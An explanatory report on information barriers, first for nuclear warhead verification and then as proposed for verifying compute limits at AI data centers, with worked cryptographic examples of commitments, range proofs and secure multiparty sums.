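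The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, works in this way. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, explain that it sorts the gamma rays by energy into 17 channels, so a template is only 17 numbers plus their uncertainties. (Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, count 16.) The comparison uses a reduced chi-square, which in its usual form is approximately

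χ² = (1/17) × Σ (xᵢ − tᵢ)² ÷ vᵢ,

where xᵢ is the reading from the inspected object in channel i, tᵢ is the template's value, and vᵢ is the variance expected from measurement noise and from ordinary differences between items. TRIS accepts the object if the result is below 4. An identical object should score about 1. An object that is off by two standard deviations in every channel scores exactly 4. By this formula, a fake that was off by seven standard deviations in one channel and matched in the rest, apart from normal noise, would score about 3.8 and pass.

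TRIS has two processors in a welded steel case, with a steel plate between them. One handles the classified spectrum, and the other runs the operator's keypad and screen. During a measurement, the only data that can pass between them is code numbers for preset messages, which travel as light through pinholes in the plate.

The template must be kept secret from the inspector, and the host must not be able to forge it. The host and the inspector therefore each supply a random number, and TRIS combines the two into a signing key that neither can work out alone. TRIS signs the template with this key, which is lost when the power goes off. At later inspections, TRIS checks the signature before using the template.

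If the host supplies a fake warhead as the reference for a template, every similar fake will pass. The usual proposal is for the inspector to pick the reference at random from warheads on active-duty missiles, because a state that relies on those missiles is unlikely to put dummies on them. This genuine reference is known as the "golden warhead".

Uranium is also hard to detect with passive systems like TRIS, because few of its low-energy gamma rays get through the surrounding materials. An Oak Ridge system that can probe objects with an external radiation source correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components in a blind test, but it had no information barrier.

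According to Yan and Glaser, experts generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes and well suited to checking many items of one type. Attributes suit a mixed collection and don't require anyone to store secret reference data. The two can also be combined, with an attribute test giving some assurance that the item used to make the template is a warhead.

### Why the two sides can't trust the same box

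Both methods depend on a sealed device that neither side trusts. The inspector wants authentication, the assurance that the device measures accurately and has no hidden switch that turns a failing result into a pass. The host wants certification, the assurance that the device reveals nothing beyond the agreed result, for instance through radio signals or a concealed memory chip.

Steps that help one side tend to alarm the other. The easiest way for the inspector to authenticate a device is to take it home after the inspection and dismantle it, but by then it has measured a real warhead and might still hold traces of the data. If it stays with the host, the host has months to alter it before the next visit. More detailed output would help the inspector spot a rigged result but also reveal more of the warhead's design.

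Seager and colleagues consider protecting secrets the more important requirement and conclude that the host must supply the equipment. Under earlier treaties, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) adds the practical reason that the host has to make sure any equipment follows the nuclear site's own safety and security rules.

### Joint design, random selection and simple electronics

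In the AVNG project, the two countries tried to reduce this mistrust by designing the device together. Luke, who worked on it at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes two meetings a year in the early stages and monthly calls. By the time of the demonstration, the American observers knew the components and how the device should behave.

The designers also gave AVNG an open mode, which displays all the data, for use with unclassified samples. Tests in this mode are useful only if the device works the same way when it measures a warhead. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes how the design guards against a device that behaves differently after testing. One computer controls the mode, and another makes the measurements. Data can travel only from the measuring computer to the control computer, so the measuring computer gets no signal that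 would let it treat a test sample differently from a warhead. The inspector still has to confirm that the wiring matches the drawings.

Luke's main lesson was that adversaries can design a device together, but it takes a great deal of work and should take much less time than it did. Staff turnover, budgets and policy decisions all caused delays. He also considered general research into "advanced information barriers" a waste of resources, because a design depends on which measurement a particular agreement needs and how its secrets could leak. His warning is reasonable, but a project that waits for a treaty will start late, and AVNG took about a decade.

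Another remedy is to make many copies and choose among them at random. In a version that Kowitt and colleagues describe, the inspector supplies n copies of the instrument, the host takes apart all but two, and the inspection uses the two survivors interchangeably. If the inspector has altered two copies, the chance that those are the two that survive is

p = 2 ÷ [n(n − 1)],

which is about 2% for 10 copies and 0.5% for 20. The formula fits an attack that needs both survivors. A single altered copy would survive one time in five if there were 10, and comparing the results from the two survivors might not reveal a copy that only recorded data. Random selection also fails if the host's examination can't find the alteration in the copies it takes apart.

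That last problem is severe with modern chips. A processor may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small to check with X-ray imaging. Some researchers have proposed "vintage verification", which uses computers from the 1980s because their parts are larger and simpler. Someone would still have to authenticate the software these computers run.

Kowitt and colleagues built an information barrier without a computer. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of them carry the raw detector signal. The rest carry timing signals or running counts. A row of lights shows the result as a binary number.

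However, changing the measurement requires physically adjusting or rebuilding the circuit. Someone could still insert a doctored part during manufacture or shipping, and the team did not address the detector, its power supply, the cables or the neutron source. Even so, checking 500 visible parts takes much less work than checking a modern chip.

### Comparing objects without measuring the secret

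All these devices measure the secret and are designed to hide it afterwards. In a 2014 paper in *Nature*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid measuring it. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The inspector shines neutrons through an object onto a row of detectors, which are tubes of gel filled with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors contain no electronics and keep their bubbles from one exposure to the next. A genuine warhead would produce a pattern with few bubbles behind its dense parts and many behind its thin ones. The host hides this pattern by secretly exposing the detectors to its exact opposite beforehand.

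Suppose that with nothing in the way each detector would collect 1,000 bubbles.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bubbles the host preloads | 700 | 500 | 300 |
| Bubbles added behind a genuine warhead | 300 | 500 | 700 |
| Total for the genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bubbles added behind a fake | 300 | 650 | 700 |
| Total for the fake | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

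The inspector sees only the totals. For a genuine warhead, every total is 1,000, which the inspector could have predicted without the inspection. The fake produces a different total at detector 2.

The random variation in bubble counts must not reveal the secret either. The standard deviation of a count is about the square root of its average. For an average total of 1,000 it is about 32, so a total of 1,150 is nearly five standard deviations too high. The host also makes the preload with neutrons, so the preload varies in the same way, and the total's standard deviation is about 32 however the bubbles divide between preload and exposure. If the host could preload exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the other 300 would vary, with a standard deviation of about 17. An inspector who measured several identical warheads could then infer the shadow from the variation.

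A dishonest host might prepare a preload to match the fake. To prevent this, the host has to provide one preloaded set for every object, including the golden warhead, and the inspector assigns the sets at random. With nine fakes, one genuine reference, nine doctored sets and one honest set, the host gets away with it only if the honest set lands on the reference, which happens one time in ten. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, put the host's overall chance of escape at no more than

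1/n + β(1 − 1/n),

where n is the number of objects and β is the chance that the test misses a mismatch. For n = 10 and β = 0.1, this is 19%. If three rounds were independent, it would fall below 1%.

When the preload and the object don't match, the totals show where they differ, so a cheating host may reveal design information. Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent, but it is also a risk for honest hosts, because a badly prepared preload would leak information in the same way.

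Their experiment at Princeton used seven detectors, with aluminium and steel cubes under a hood. The item identical to the reference gave results well within normal scatter (P = 0.47, where a small value would signal a mismatch). The test easily detected three of the four fakes, one with the pattern swapped from left to right, one with a steel cube added and one with a steel cube removed. The fourth fake, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, gave P = 0.013, so a test with a 1% false alarm rate would have passed it. The team suggested a tighter criterion or repeated tests to catch such fakes. The experiment used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

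### The experiments at MIT

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) scrambled the measurement physically. I-Connect007's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb* describes their 2019 test at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, in which they sent a neutron beam through a stand-in for a warhead and then through an encrypting filter. The host keeps the filter's composition secret and uses the same filter for the golden warhead and each inspected one, so genuine warheads give matching results.

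If 12% of the neutrons at some energy get through both the warhead and the filter, the inspector can't tell whether the warhead passes 40% and the filter 30%, or the warhead 60% and the filter 20%. The inspector does learn that the warhead passes at least 12%. A thicker filter would make this bound less informative, but the measurement would take longer.

In 2026, the MIT team and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory combined a filter with the 500-part circuit, which counts neutrons in two agreed time windows. One window covers an energy that uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and the other covers an energy that neither sample absorbs strongly. The ratio between the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium, which stood in for the genuine warhead, and 0.482 for a depleted uranium fake, a difference of six standard deviations.

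The result is encouraging, but it comes only from tests on flat uranium plates during the two days when the neutron generator ran steadily. On other runs, the generator's output varied by more than 15% within a day. The team has not yet tested the circuit with plutonium or with fakes that copy a warhead's materials but not its shape.

Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that adds deep learning and an interactive zero-knowledge protocol to this kind of physical cryptography.

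### What treaties have used

No state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of another state's warheads under an arms control agreement, according to Kowitt and colleagues. No treaty in force uses an information barrier to authenticate warheads, and New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Inspectors under earlier treaties used radiation detectors for simpler checks, such as whether an object declared non-nuclear gave off neutrons.

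The closest thing to routine use is at the Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. Pantex has used template matching since 1994 to confirm the identity of pits in their containers. This shows that matching works on real weapon parts over many years, but the host and the inspector belong to the same government, so neither has to suspect the other of rigging the equipment. Sandia has kept developing the method, and *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon et al., 2024) describes a new version with the same two-processor design.

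Attribute measurements came closest to being used under an agreement at Mayak, where Russia built, with American help, a store for plutonium from its weapons. Russia decided to store only plutonium it had converted into unclassified forms. This removed the need for an information barrier, but it also left inspectors with no way to verify that the plutonium had come from warheads.

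## Information barriers for AI data centers

Designers of compute verification have borrowed the idea of an information barrier from warhead authentication, although no treaty has used one for that purpose. Metering a data center is easier than measuring plutonium through a sealed container, but the equipment and workload in a working data center change constantly, which complicates the task.

### The warhead design, part by part

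The table compares AVNG, the plutonium device that Russia demonstrated at Sarov in 2009, with a barrier that could check the reference agreement.

| Part | AVNG | Compute barrier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | One sealed container | All the accelerators at a declared site |
| Sensors | Gamma-ray and neutron detectors | Power meters, taps on network cables, or circuits inside the chips |
| Secrets the host must supply | Only the object itself | An account of the site's work and, for some checks, models and data |
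| Calculation | Isotopic ratio and mass, each compared with a threshold | Measured computing minus declared computing, compared with a limit, plus repeats of sampled work |
| Output | Green or red lights | A signed "within the limit" or "over the limit", on a schedule |
| Memory | Readings vanish when the power goes off | Running totals and records that last for months or years |

AVNG needed only the container from the host. An information barrier for compute also needs the host's account of all the work done at the site, because without it the barrier could misclassify a chatbot's workload as a secret training run.

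The sensors affect how much the enclosure has to protect. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report, Harack, Trager and colleagues warn that very frequent readings of a chip's power use can leak the data it is processing. Aggregated readings don't have this risk, but they still allow a good estimate of the computing done. A meter that adds up its readings before storing anything is therefore safer than one that stores them all and adds them up later.

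A circuit as simple as the 500-part neutron counter could perhaps subtract a declared total from a measured one. But testing whether the declared work was real involves rerunning a sample of it, which requires accelerators, so the main proposals put a whole computer cluster behind the barrier.

### Clusters that both sides guard

Baker and colleagues describe a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that the host and inspector can physically secure together. The cluster would take in sensor data and the models, code and data behind the host's declarations, and would output only compliance results.

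Of the paper's three technical layers, security features inside the chips would reveal the most, but the inspector may not trust the supplier, and the host might have to replace insecure chips. Network taps and power meters can be added to existing hardware, though the strongest taps would need redesigned parts next to the chips. The paper lists the clusters, suitable taps and tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that someone still has to build or find.

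Harack and colleagues would do the checking in a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and guard together. Hardware at the host's own site would produce commitments, short cryptographic seals that hide a record but prevent later changes to it. The host would later supply the records to the neutral site, where computers would confirm that they match the seals, run the agreed tests, and release the results to both sides. The commitments could come from security features already in some AI chips, or from purpose-built devices on the network. The report estimates that such devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, but says that the cost and difficulty of using them at scale are unknown.

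Cankaya wants confidential data, even when encrypted, to stay in the host's building. His auditing room holds at least three small clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party, each with its own supply chain. Each cluster receives the same records, checks them against the commitments, repeats the computation and screens the result. Nothing leaves unless the clusters' answers agree. If the records pass, the output can be just the list of seals the inspector asked about, so the inspector learns only that the records passed.

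With a neutral site, the parties have only one place to guard, but the host must send its most valuable secrets there. A room at every data center would keep the secrets on site, but an agreement covering 50 sites would need 50 rooms, and a leak from any one of them could be serious. Cankaya leaves this choice open. The rooms could be as small as three server racks, which would make extreme precautions affordable.

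### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

These checks are only as good as the records that feed them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster. Their gateway device sits on the cables between the cluster and the outside world, and it would work like this:

1. The host and the inspector each commit to some random numbers, reveal them, and combine them, so neither controls the result. TRIS, the American warhead system, made its signing key in a similar way.
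2. The device uses these numbers to overwrite the parts of each data packet's label where a sender could hide a message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing can't carry one.
3. It computes a hash of each group of packets. A hash is a fingerprint, here 256 bits long, which nobody can run backwards to recover the data.
4. Only the hashes go to the inspector, along a separate optical fibre. A glass splitter sends the host a copy of the same light, so the host can recompute the hashes and see that nothing else went out.
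5. The host stores the traffic. The inspector later picks hashes at random, and the host must supply the matching data to a secure facility that repeats the work.

The only parts of this design that both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as the splitters, so no processor has to be trusted by both.

The team has not built the device. It ran a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second and estimated the rest from published figures. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs answering users at full speed would send out roughly 320 gigabits a second, about 8,000 times as much. Existing components can probably handle that rate. The team calculates that one reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second with 13% of its circuits.

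| Quantity | Estimate by Cankaya and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| Hashes the inspector stores, per year | 200 petabytes for 100,000 GPUs |
| Traffic the host stores, per year | 1,260 petabytes, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million |
| Random checks for a 96% chance of catching false reports, if 0.1% of records are false | 3,200 |
| Room for hidden messages in the model's answers | Up to 40 megabits a second for 200,000 GPUs |
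| Room for hidden messages in faked breakdowns | About 1 kilobit a day for 200,000 GPUs |

The storage figures are deliberately high because they assume that every token (a word or piece of a word) travels in its own packet with its own hash. The 3,200 checks are also more than the reference agreement requires, because work amounting to 0.1% of the example facility's output would take about 90 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

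The 40 megabits a second is a more serious problem. A model's answers can vary slightly when the same computation runs again, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest host could hide a message in them. In the worst case, where the host controls every answer and the cluster runs at full speed, it could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable. Cankaya argues that this is practical if the host logs its hardware, software and settings, of which only one, the number of requests that the chips process together, changes during operation.

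For the reference agreement, the gateway has a bigger gap. It monitors results leaving the cluster, so it would not directly detect a secret training run whose finished model stayed inside. Cankaya and colleagues say other checks on computing use have to cover this. Power meters could help, as they would with jobs missing from a company's logs.

The hashes can also leak information. If each covered a single token, the inspector could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and find the one that matches. The paper estimates that one specialized chip could recover ordinary text of up to about seven tokens in a month, and it recommends hashing at least ten tokens at a time. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this kind of recovery.

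If the device hashes a fixed number of packets at a time, a busy site sends more hashes than an idle one, so the number of hashes also lets the inspector follow the site's activity hour by hour. That fails the strict definition of a minimal report. The paper also allows hashing by time window, so a site could send one hash a second however busy it was, but each check would then cover more work. One second of inference at the example facility would take 100 accelerators about 17 minutes to repeat.

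### Attestation by the chips themselves

The barrier could also be inside the accelerator. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how a TEE can show an outsider which program it is running. As the chip starts up, it hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer put in the chip. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of an approved program. The result is a yes or no and discloses none of the data the program handles.

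An approved program could also apply the agreement's rules. Gloria Z suggests requiring the program to record each job's compute use and add a summary to a tamper-evident log. For the reference agreement, a program that counted operations could report only whether a run had passed 10^26 FLOP.

Apple, WhatsApp and Google already use this technology in commercial services to assure customers that the company can't read what customers send to an AI model. Using it for a treaty is harder for several reasons.

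An attestation covers one program, but a chip can run several programs in separate compartments, so every attestation could be true while part of the chip's time goes to something else. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of a 10,000-GPU site could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs at that threshold. The reference agreement's limit is 100 times higher, and 1% of the example facility's capacity would need about nine years to reach it.

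The hash must also cover everything that affects the program's behaviour, including its settings. The hash changes whenever the host updates the software, so the inspector has to approve each new version and can see how often the host makes changes. A fixed update schedule would hide this, but security patches can't always wait for the next scheduled date.

The hardest problem is that anyone with the manufacturer's keys could, in principle, produce valid attestations for a program that never ran. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are American, so if the United States is the host, China would be relying on keys from the host's own industry. If China is the host and uses American chips, it has to worry about what else those chips might disclose. Gloria Z suggests spreading the trust over keys from several parties and moving to open chip designs, some of which are already in commercial products. Power and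 network readings could also expose work that the attestations leave out.

### How much of this exists

The separate parts are more advanced than any complete system.

| Proposal | Where the checking happens | What leaves | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baker and colleagues | Small clusters that both sides secure | Compliance results | Design with a list of unsolved problems |
| Harack and colleagues | Neutral data center | Test results, with commitments sent earlier | Design; some chips already have the security features it could use |
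| Cankaya | Three clusters in the host's building | Hashes, then a verdict on sampled records | Draft design; similar taps are in commercial use elsewhere |
| TEE attestation | Inside the chip | A signed hash of the software | In commercial use for private AI services, but not for treaties |

Stock exchanges already use network taps to record trades for regulators, but those taps don't have to withstand a hostile state that owns the building. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is creating a pilot that combines taps with repeated computation. The pilot covers one rack of Nvidia H200s, while the example facility has about 3,100 racks.

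Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team, a group that attacks a system to find its flaws, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This arrangement is better than the one used for the nuclear demonstrations at Los Alamos and Sarov, where the laboratories that owned the equipment ran the tests.

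### Where the comparison with warheads is weak

AVNG could protect its readings by deleting them. A compute barrier has to keep some data, because a slow secret run may show up only in the total for a whole year. The device could store just the running total and delete the individual readings. Under the commitment schemes, the host stores any detailed records and the inspector holds only cryptographic commitments to them.

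Cankaya considers long storage an advantage because inspectors could examine old records with newer software, so a cheat would have to anticipate every future test, though an honest host would too. Long storage conflicts with Daley's request for limits on how long the system keeps data, and the parties would have to agree on a date after which the host could destroy its records.

Unlike a warhead, a data center also changes between inspections. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to work intensively at first, then return for random and short-notice checks and when the host replaces failed parts or reconfigures equipment. Repairs alone could overwhelm them. At the failure rate Cankaya and colleagues take from Meta's training of Llama 3, one per 50,000 GPU-hours, the example facility would have 48 failures a day. Even if only one in ten needed a new part, inspectors would have to attend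 about five repairs a day. A permanent team or a stock of inspected spares would be more practical than calling inspectors back for each repair.

The main difference between warheads and AI data centers is that plutonium has the same isotopic ratio whatever its owner intends, while the same chips can do legal work in the morning and forbidden work in the afternoon. Examining the hardware cannot show which work it did, so the inspector needs a record made at the time and a way to check that the record is true. Repeating the computation provides that check. This resembles the template method for warheads, but it needs no genuine reference object because the inspector's trusted computer produces the reference. The reference agreement avoids part of the difficulty because it restricts a quantity.

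### When the answers add up

An information barrier for warhead inspections gives a few answers per object, whereas one for an AI data center might run 3,200 checks a month. If the barrier reported each pass or fail separately, up to 3,200 bits would leave the site every month. A compliant host passes every fixed check, so those results reveal only that it complies. The risk comes from checks that the inspector can vary, as with a movable alert threshold.

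Harack and colleagues give an example in which the host feeds its declared electricity grid into a sealed calculation and the inspector feeds in its own intelligence estimates. By choosing its input carefully, the inspector could learn more than the parties intended. The host might also learn how much the inspector's spies know.

One remedy is to require both sides to sign the test software before the cluster will run it, and to cap the number of questions. The signing requirement makes it harder to allow secret tests, though Harack and colleagues want some test content kept secret so that hosts can't prepare for it.

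Another is to release one verdict for the whole batch, either "all passed" or "at least one failed". The inspector then receives at most 12 bits a year, and a single false record still changes the verdict. But pooling multiplies accidents. If an honest record fails its check with probability ε, the batch fails with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^3200.

With ε at one in 10,000, an honest host would fail in 27% of months. Reducing that to 1% would require an ε of about three in a million.

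The parties could instead ignore up to two mismatches a month. The false alarm rate would then be about 0.4%, but if 0.1% of the records were false, the chance of catching the host would fall from 97% to 68%. Exactly repeatable computation would avoid this compromise, so it would help with false alarms as well as hidden messages.

### Tampering, leaks and foreign chips

The host owns the building and can practise attacking copies of the monitoring equipment until an attack works. Harack and colleagues recommend inspecting all the hardware involved and then watching it continuously with cameras and other sensors. Most of these measures don't reveal the host's secrets, because a sensor can detect that someone has opened a cabinet without detecting what the chips inside are computing. Independent streams of evidence also help, because an attacker has to falsify all of them at once. However,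 Harack and colleagues cite a finding that few, if any, institutions could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states.

A host might also send signals that bypass the taps. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes limiting such signals to a few kilobits a second instead of trying to eliminate them. At 5 kilobits a second, a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to get out. The limit comes from a standard formula in information theory,

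C = B log₂(1 + S ÷ N),

where C is the most data a channel can carry per second, B is its bandwidth, S is the strength of the signal and N is the strength of the noise. Metal enclosures reduce S and deliberate interference raises N. If the signal is 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, a channel with a bandwidth of one gigahertz carries only about one kilobit a second. Sensors and unannounced inspections would make it risky to use a stronger signal. The proposal puts the cost of the equipment below 1% of the cluster's, but this rests on a three-week survey of the literature.

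Leaking a few kilobits a second to the inspector would be far too much, because the auditing clusters handle model weights and customer data. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. The inspector's taps therefore send no timestamps, since their last digits could hide a message. Instead, both sides record when the hashes arrive. A host-owned device receives each outgoing signal and retransmits it, which removes anything hidden in the light or its timing. Another splitter lets the inspector check that this device hasn't altered the content.

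Deliberate faults are harder to prevent. A malicious device can give a wrong answer at a chosen moment, which stops a result from leaving and discloses one bit. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on an acceptable number of faults and investigate any device that exceeds it. If the limit were one fault a month, a device could leak about 12 bits a year this way, or somewhat more if the timing of each fault also carried information.

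Distrust of foreign chips has no direct solution. Cankaya quotes a review of nuclear verification that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics. He proposes that each side trust only its own simple computer and use fast foreign accelerators for the heavy work. The simple computer gives the accelerator the inputs of a declared job but not the result the host claimed, so a compromised accelerator can't copy that result. The simple computer then compares the accelerator's result with the claimed one. The accelerator still handles the model and the data, so it has to stay inside the guarded room.

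The three clusters protect each side from the others' chips, but also give each side a veto. A host in breach could program its own cluster to disagree whenever a check was about to fail, then blame a fault. Cankaya treats any disagreement as grounds for investigation, and wants the parties to agree beforehand on steps that end in a finding of either error or malice. He leaves the details open, partly because they are political.

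## Cryptographic proofs of totals and thresholds

Information barriers protect secrets with guarded rooms and equipment that both sides have inspected. Cryptography can do part of this job with arithmetic. The host publishes numbers that conceal its records, then proves a statement about those records, for example that their total is below a limit. The inspector can check the proof on its own computer, so neither side has to trust the other's chips for this step.

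### Commitments that add up

Hashing a record is enough to stop the host from changing it later, but nobody can add up numbers from their hashes. The cryptographer Torben Pedersen published a kind of commitment in 1991 that makes this possible. To commit to a number x, the host picks a random number r and publishes

C = g^x h^r,

where g and h are public constants and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large public prime. C reveals nothing about x, because for every other possible x there is some r that would give the same C. The host is still bound to its x, since finding that other r means solving a problem, the discrete logarithm, that nobody can solve for the numbers used in practice. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum:

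g^x₁ h^r₁ × g^x₂ h^r₂ = g^(x₁ + x₂) h^(r₁ + r₂).

In this example, three racks of 32 chips can each supply at most 23,040 chip-hours in 30 days, and together they may use no more than 50,000. A tiny prime, 167, with g = 4 and h = 9, is enough to show the steps.

| | Chip-hours, in thousands (x) | Random number (r) | Commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rack 1 | 12 | 5 | 64 |
| Rack 2 | 19 | 20 | 6 |
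| Rack 3 | 16 | 33 | 126 |
| All three | 47 | 58 | 121 |

The inspector sees only the last column. Multiplying 64 × 6 × 126 gives 48,384, which leaves a remainder of 121 when divided by 167. If the agreement calls for an exact total, the host reveals 47 and 58, and the inspector checks that 4^47 × 9^58 leaves the same remainder. The inspector learns the total for the three racks but not how it is split among them.

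With a prime this small, the host could cheat. Since 9^64 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by the prime, the host can work out that a figure of 18 with a random number of 1 produces the same commitment for rack 2 as a figure of 19 with a random number of 20. A much larger prime prevents this, as long as nobody chose g and h with a known relation between them. A powerful quantum computer might someday let a host open a commitment to a false figure, but even then an inspector couldn't recover the hidden figures from old commitments. This is useful to a host worried about what a rival may do with stored data in 20 years.

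### Proving that a total is below the limit

For a threshold, the host should not have to reveal even the 47. It can use a range proof, which shows that a committed number lies between two bounds.

The difficulty is that exponents in this arithmetic wrap around. With these constants they run from 0 to 82 and start again, so a negative number looks the same as a large positive one. If the racks had used 54,000 chip-hours, the gap to the limit would be −4, which becomes 79. The host therefore has to show that the gap is a small positive number:

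1. Both sides divide g^50 by the combined commitment, 121, which gives 84. This is a commitment to the gap. The host knows that the gap is 3, and the inspector doesn't.
2. The host writes 3 with six binary digits, 000011, and commits to each digit separately. It picks the random numbers so that the six commitments, raised to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and multiplied together, give 84.
3. For each digit's commitment B, the host proves that it contains 0 or 1. If the digit is 0, B is a power of h. If the digit is 1, B ÷ g is a power of h. The host proves that it knows the power in one of these cases without showing which.

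Six binary digits can express only the numbers from 0 to 63, so a host with a gap of 79 can't produce a proof. Each rack's figure also needs a range proof showing that it is between 0 and 23. Otherwise the host could enter −20 for an idle rack to cancel out the work of a busy one.

The inspector learns that the total is at most 50,000 and nothing more. The proof looks equally random for every compliant total, so it meets the strict definition of a minimal report. It can also be short. With Bulletproofs, a newer form of range proof published in 2018, a proof for a 64-bit number takes less than 700 bytes. The cryptocurrency Monero adopted Bulletproofs that year to hide the amounts in its transactions.

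For the reference agreement, the proof would need to bound the unexplained remainder, which is the measured total minus the declared uses. The meters would commit to the total and the host to each declared use, and dividing the meters' commitment by the host's would give a commitment to the remainder. The host would then prove that the remainder lies between, say, −4.7% and +4.7% of the site's output. The range has to extend below zero because measurement error can make a compliant site's remainder negative. The parties would also need to stop a meter from choosing its random numbers so that the commitments carry a hidden message. They could do this by deriving the numbers from a random seed that both sides supplied, if the host could recompute each commitment.

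Some designs for proving facts about AI training already use sums like these. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) would disclose coarse counts of sensitive training data through additive commitments without revealing which examples a developer used. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a running count of the operations in a training run. At every step t, a proof would show that

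F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t) and F(t) ≤ the committed maximum.

Their counter is public, so an inspector could tell how fast the run was going. A committed counter with a range proof would hide the pace.

Either version covers only one declared run. To cover the rest of the host's computing, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the developer prove that none of its workloads contributed to a forbidden run, and that their total FLOP equals the full capacity of its data centers.

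### Sealed records and random openings

A range proof doesn't show whether each committed figure matches the underlying log. To let the inspector check this, the host can seal its logs as it makes them and later open a few at the inspector's request.

A Merkle tree keeps the seals small. The host hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. At the example facility, one 256-bit root a day could seal all 8.6 billion per-chip readings. To open one reading, the host would supply the reading and 34 hashes, about a kilobyte, and the inspector would recompute the root. The host needs to mix a random number into each record. Otherwise the inspector could identify a reading from its hash by trying every possible value, as with hashes of single tokens.

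The chance of catching a false record follows the same formula as for sampled checks on declared work. If 5% of the records are false, 59 random openings catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. The number of openings needed depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the total, so 59 work as well for a billion records as for a million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the same formula with 4,605 openings, which would miss a 1% deviation about once in 10^20 attempts.

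The host has to seal its records before anyone draws the sample, or it could make sure the sampled records were true and falsify the rest. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor signs the end of the sealed chain before opening the random seed that picks the records.

The number of openings needed also depends on what a cheat stands to lose. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptographers who study opponents that want to stay hidden. It says that cheating is deterred if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If the loss were ten times the gain, a detection probability above 10% would be enough, and three openings would provide it when 5% of the records were false. A government that expects a decisive advantage from one secret model might value the gain more than the loss, and no sample would then deter it.

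Opening random records can also let an inspector recover roughly the facility total that the range proof had hidden. Suppose each record gives one rack's average load for an hour, and loads vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of 59 opened records would then estimate the site's load with a standard error of about 2.6 points (20 ÷ √59). The host should therefore open records inside a sealed auditing room that releases only a verdict, or prove in zero knowledge that the records are correct.

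An inspector may also want to open particular records, such as those from a night when a satellite detected unusual heat. This is efficient, but the host learns from the request what the inspector noticed. Mixing such requests with random ones would hide the inspector's reasons.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a version for AI models called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to its training data and model weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any agreed calculation on the sealed data. Parties to an agreement could use this to answer questions that nobody had thought of during training, though each answer would reveal something new.

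### National totals without company figures

States may want to compare national totals while their companies want to hide their figures from each other. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without pooling their inputs. To calculate a sum, each company splits its figure into random shares and sends one to each of the others.

Suppose three companies used 40, 25 and 60 million chip-hours, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 1,000.

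| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum of shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A | 312 | 905 | 823 | 40 |
| Company B | 477 | 130 | 418 | 25 |
| Company C | 88 | 641 | 331 | 60 |
| Column total | 877 | 676 | 572 | 125 |

Each company sees only its own row and the column sent to it. It publishes its column total, and the three totals add up to 125 million. Company B received 905 from A and 641 from C, but these are random numbers, so B can't learn anything about either company's use from them.

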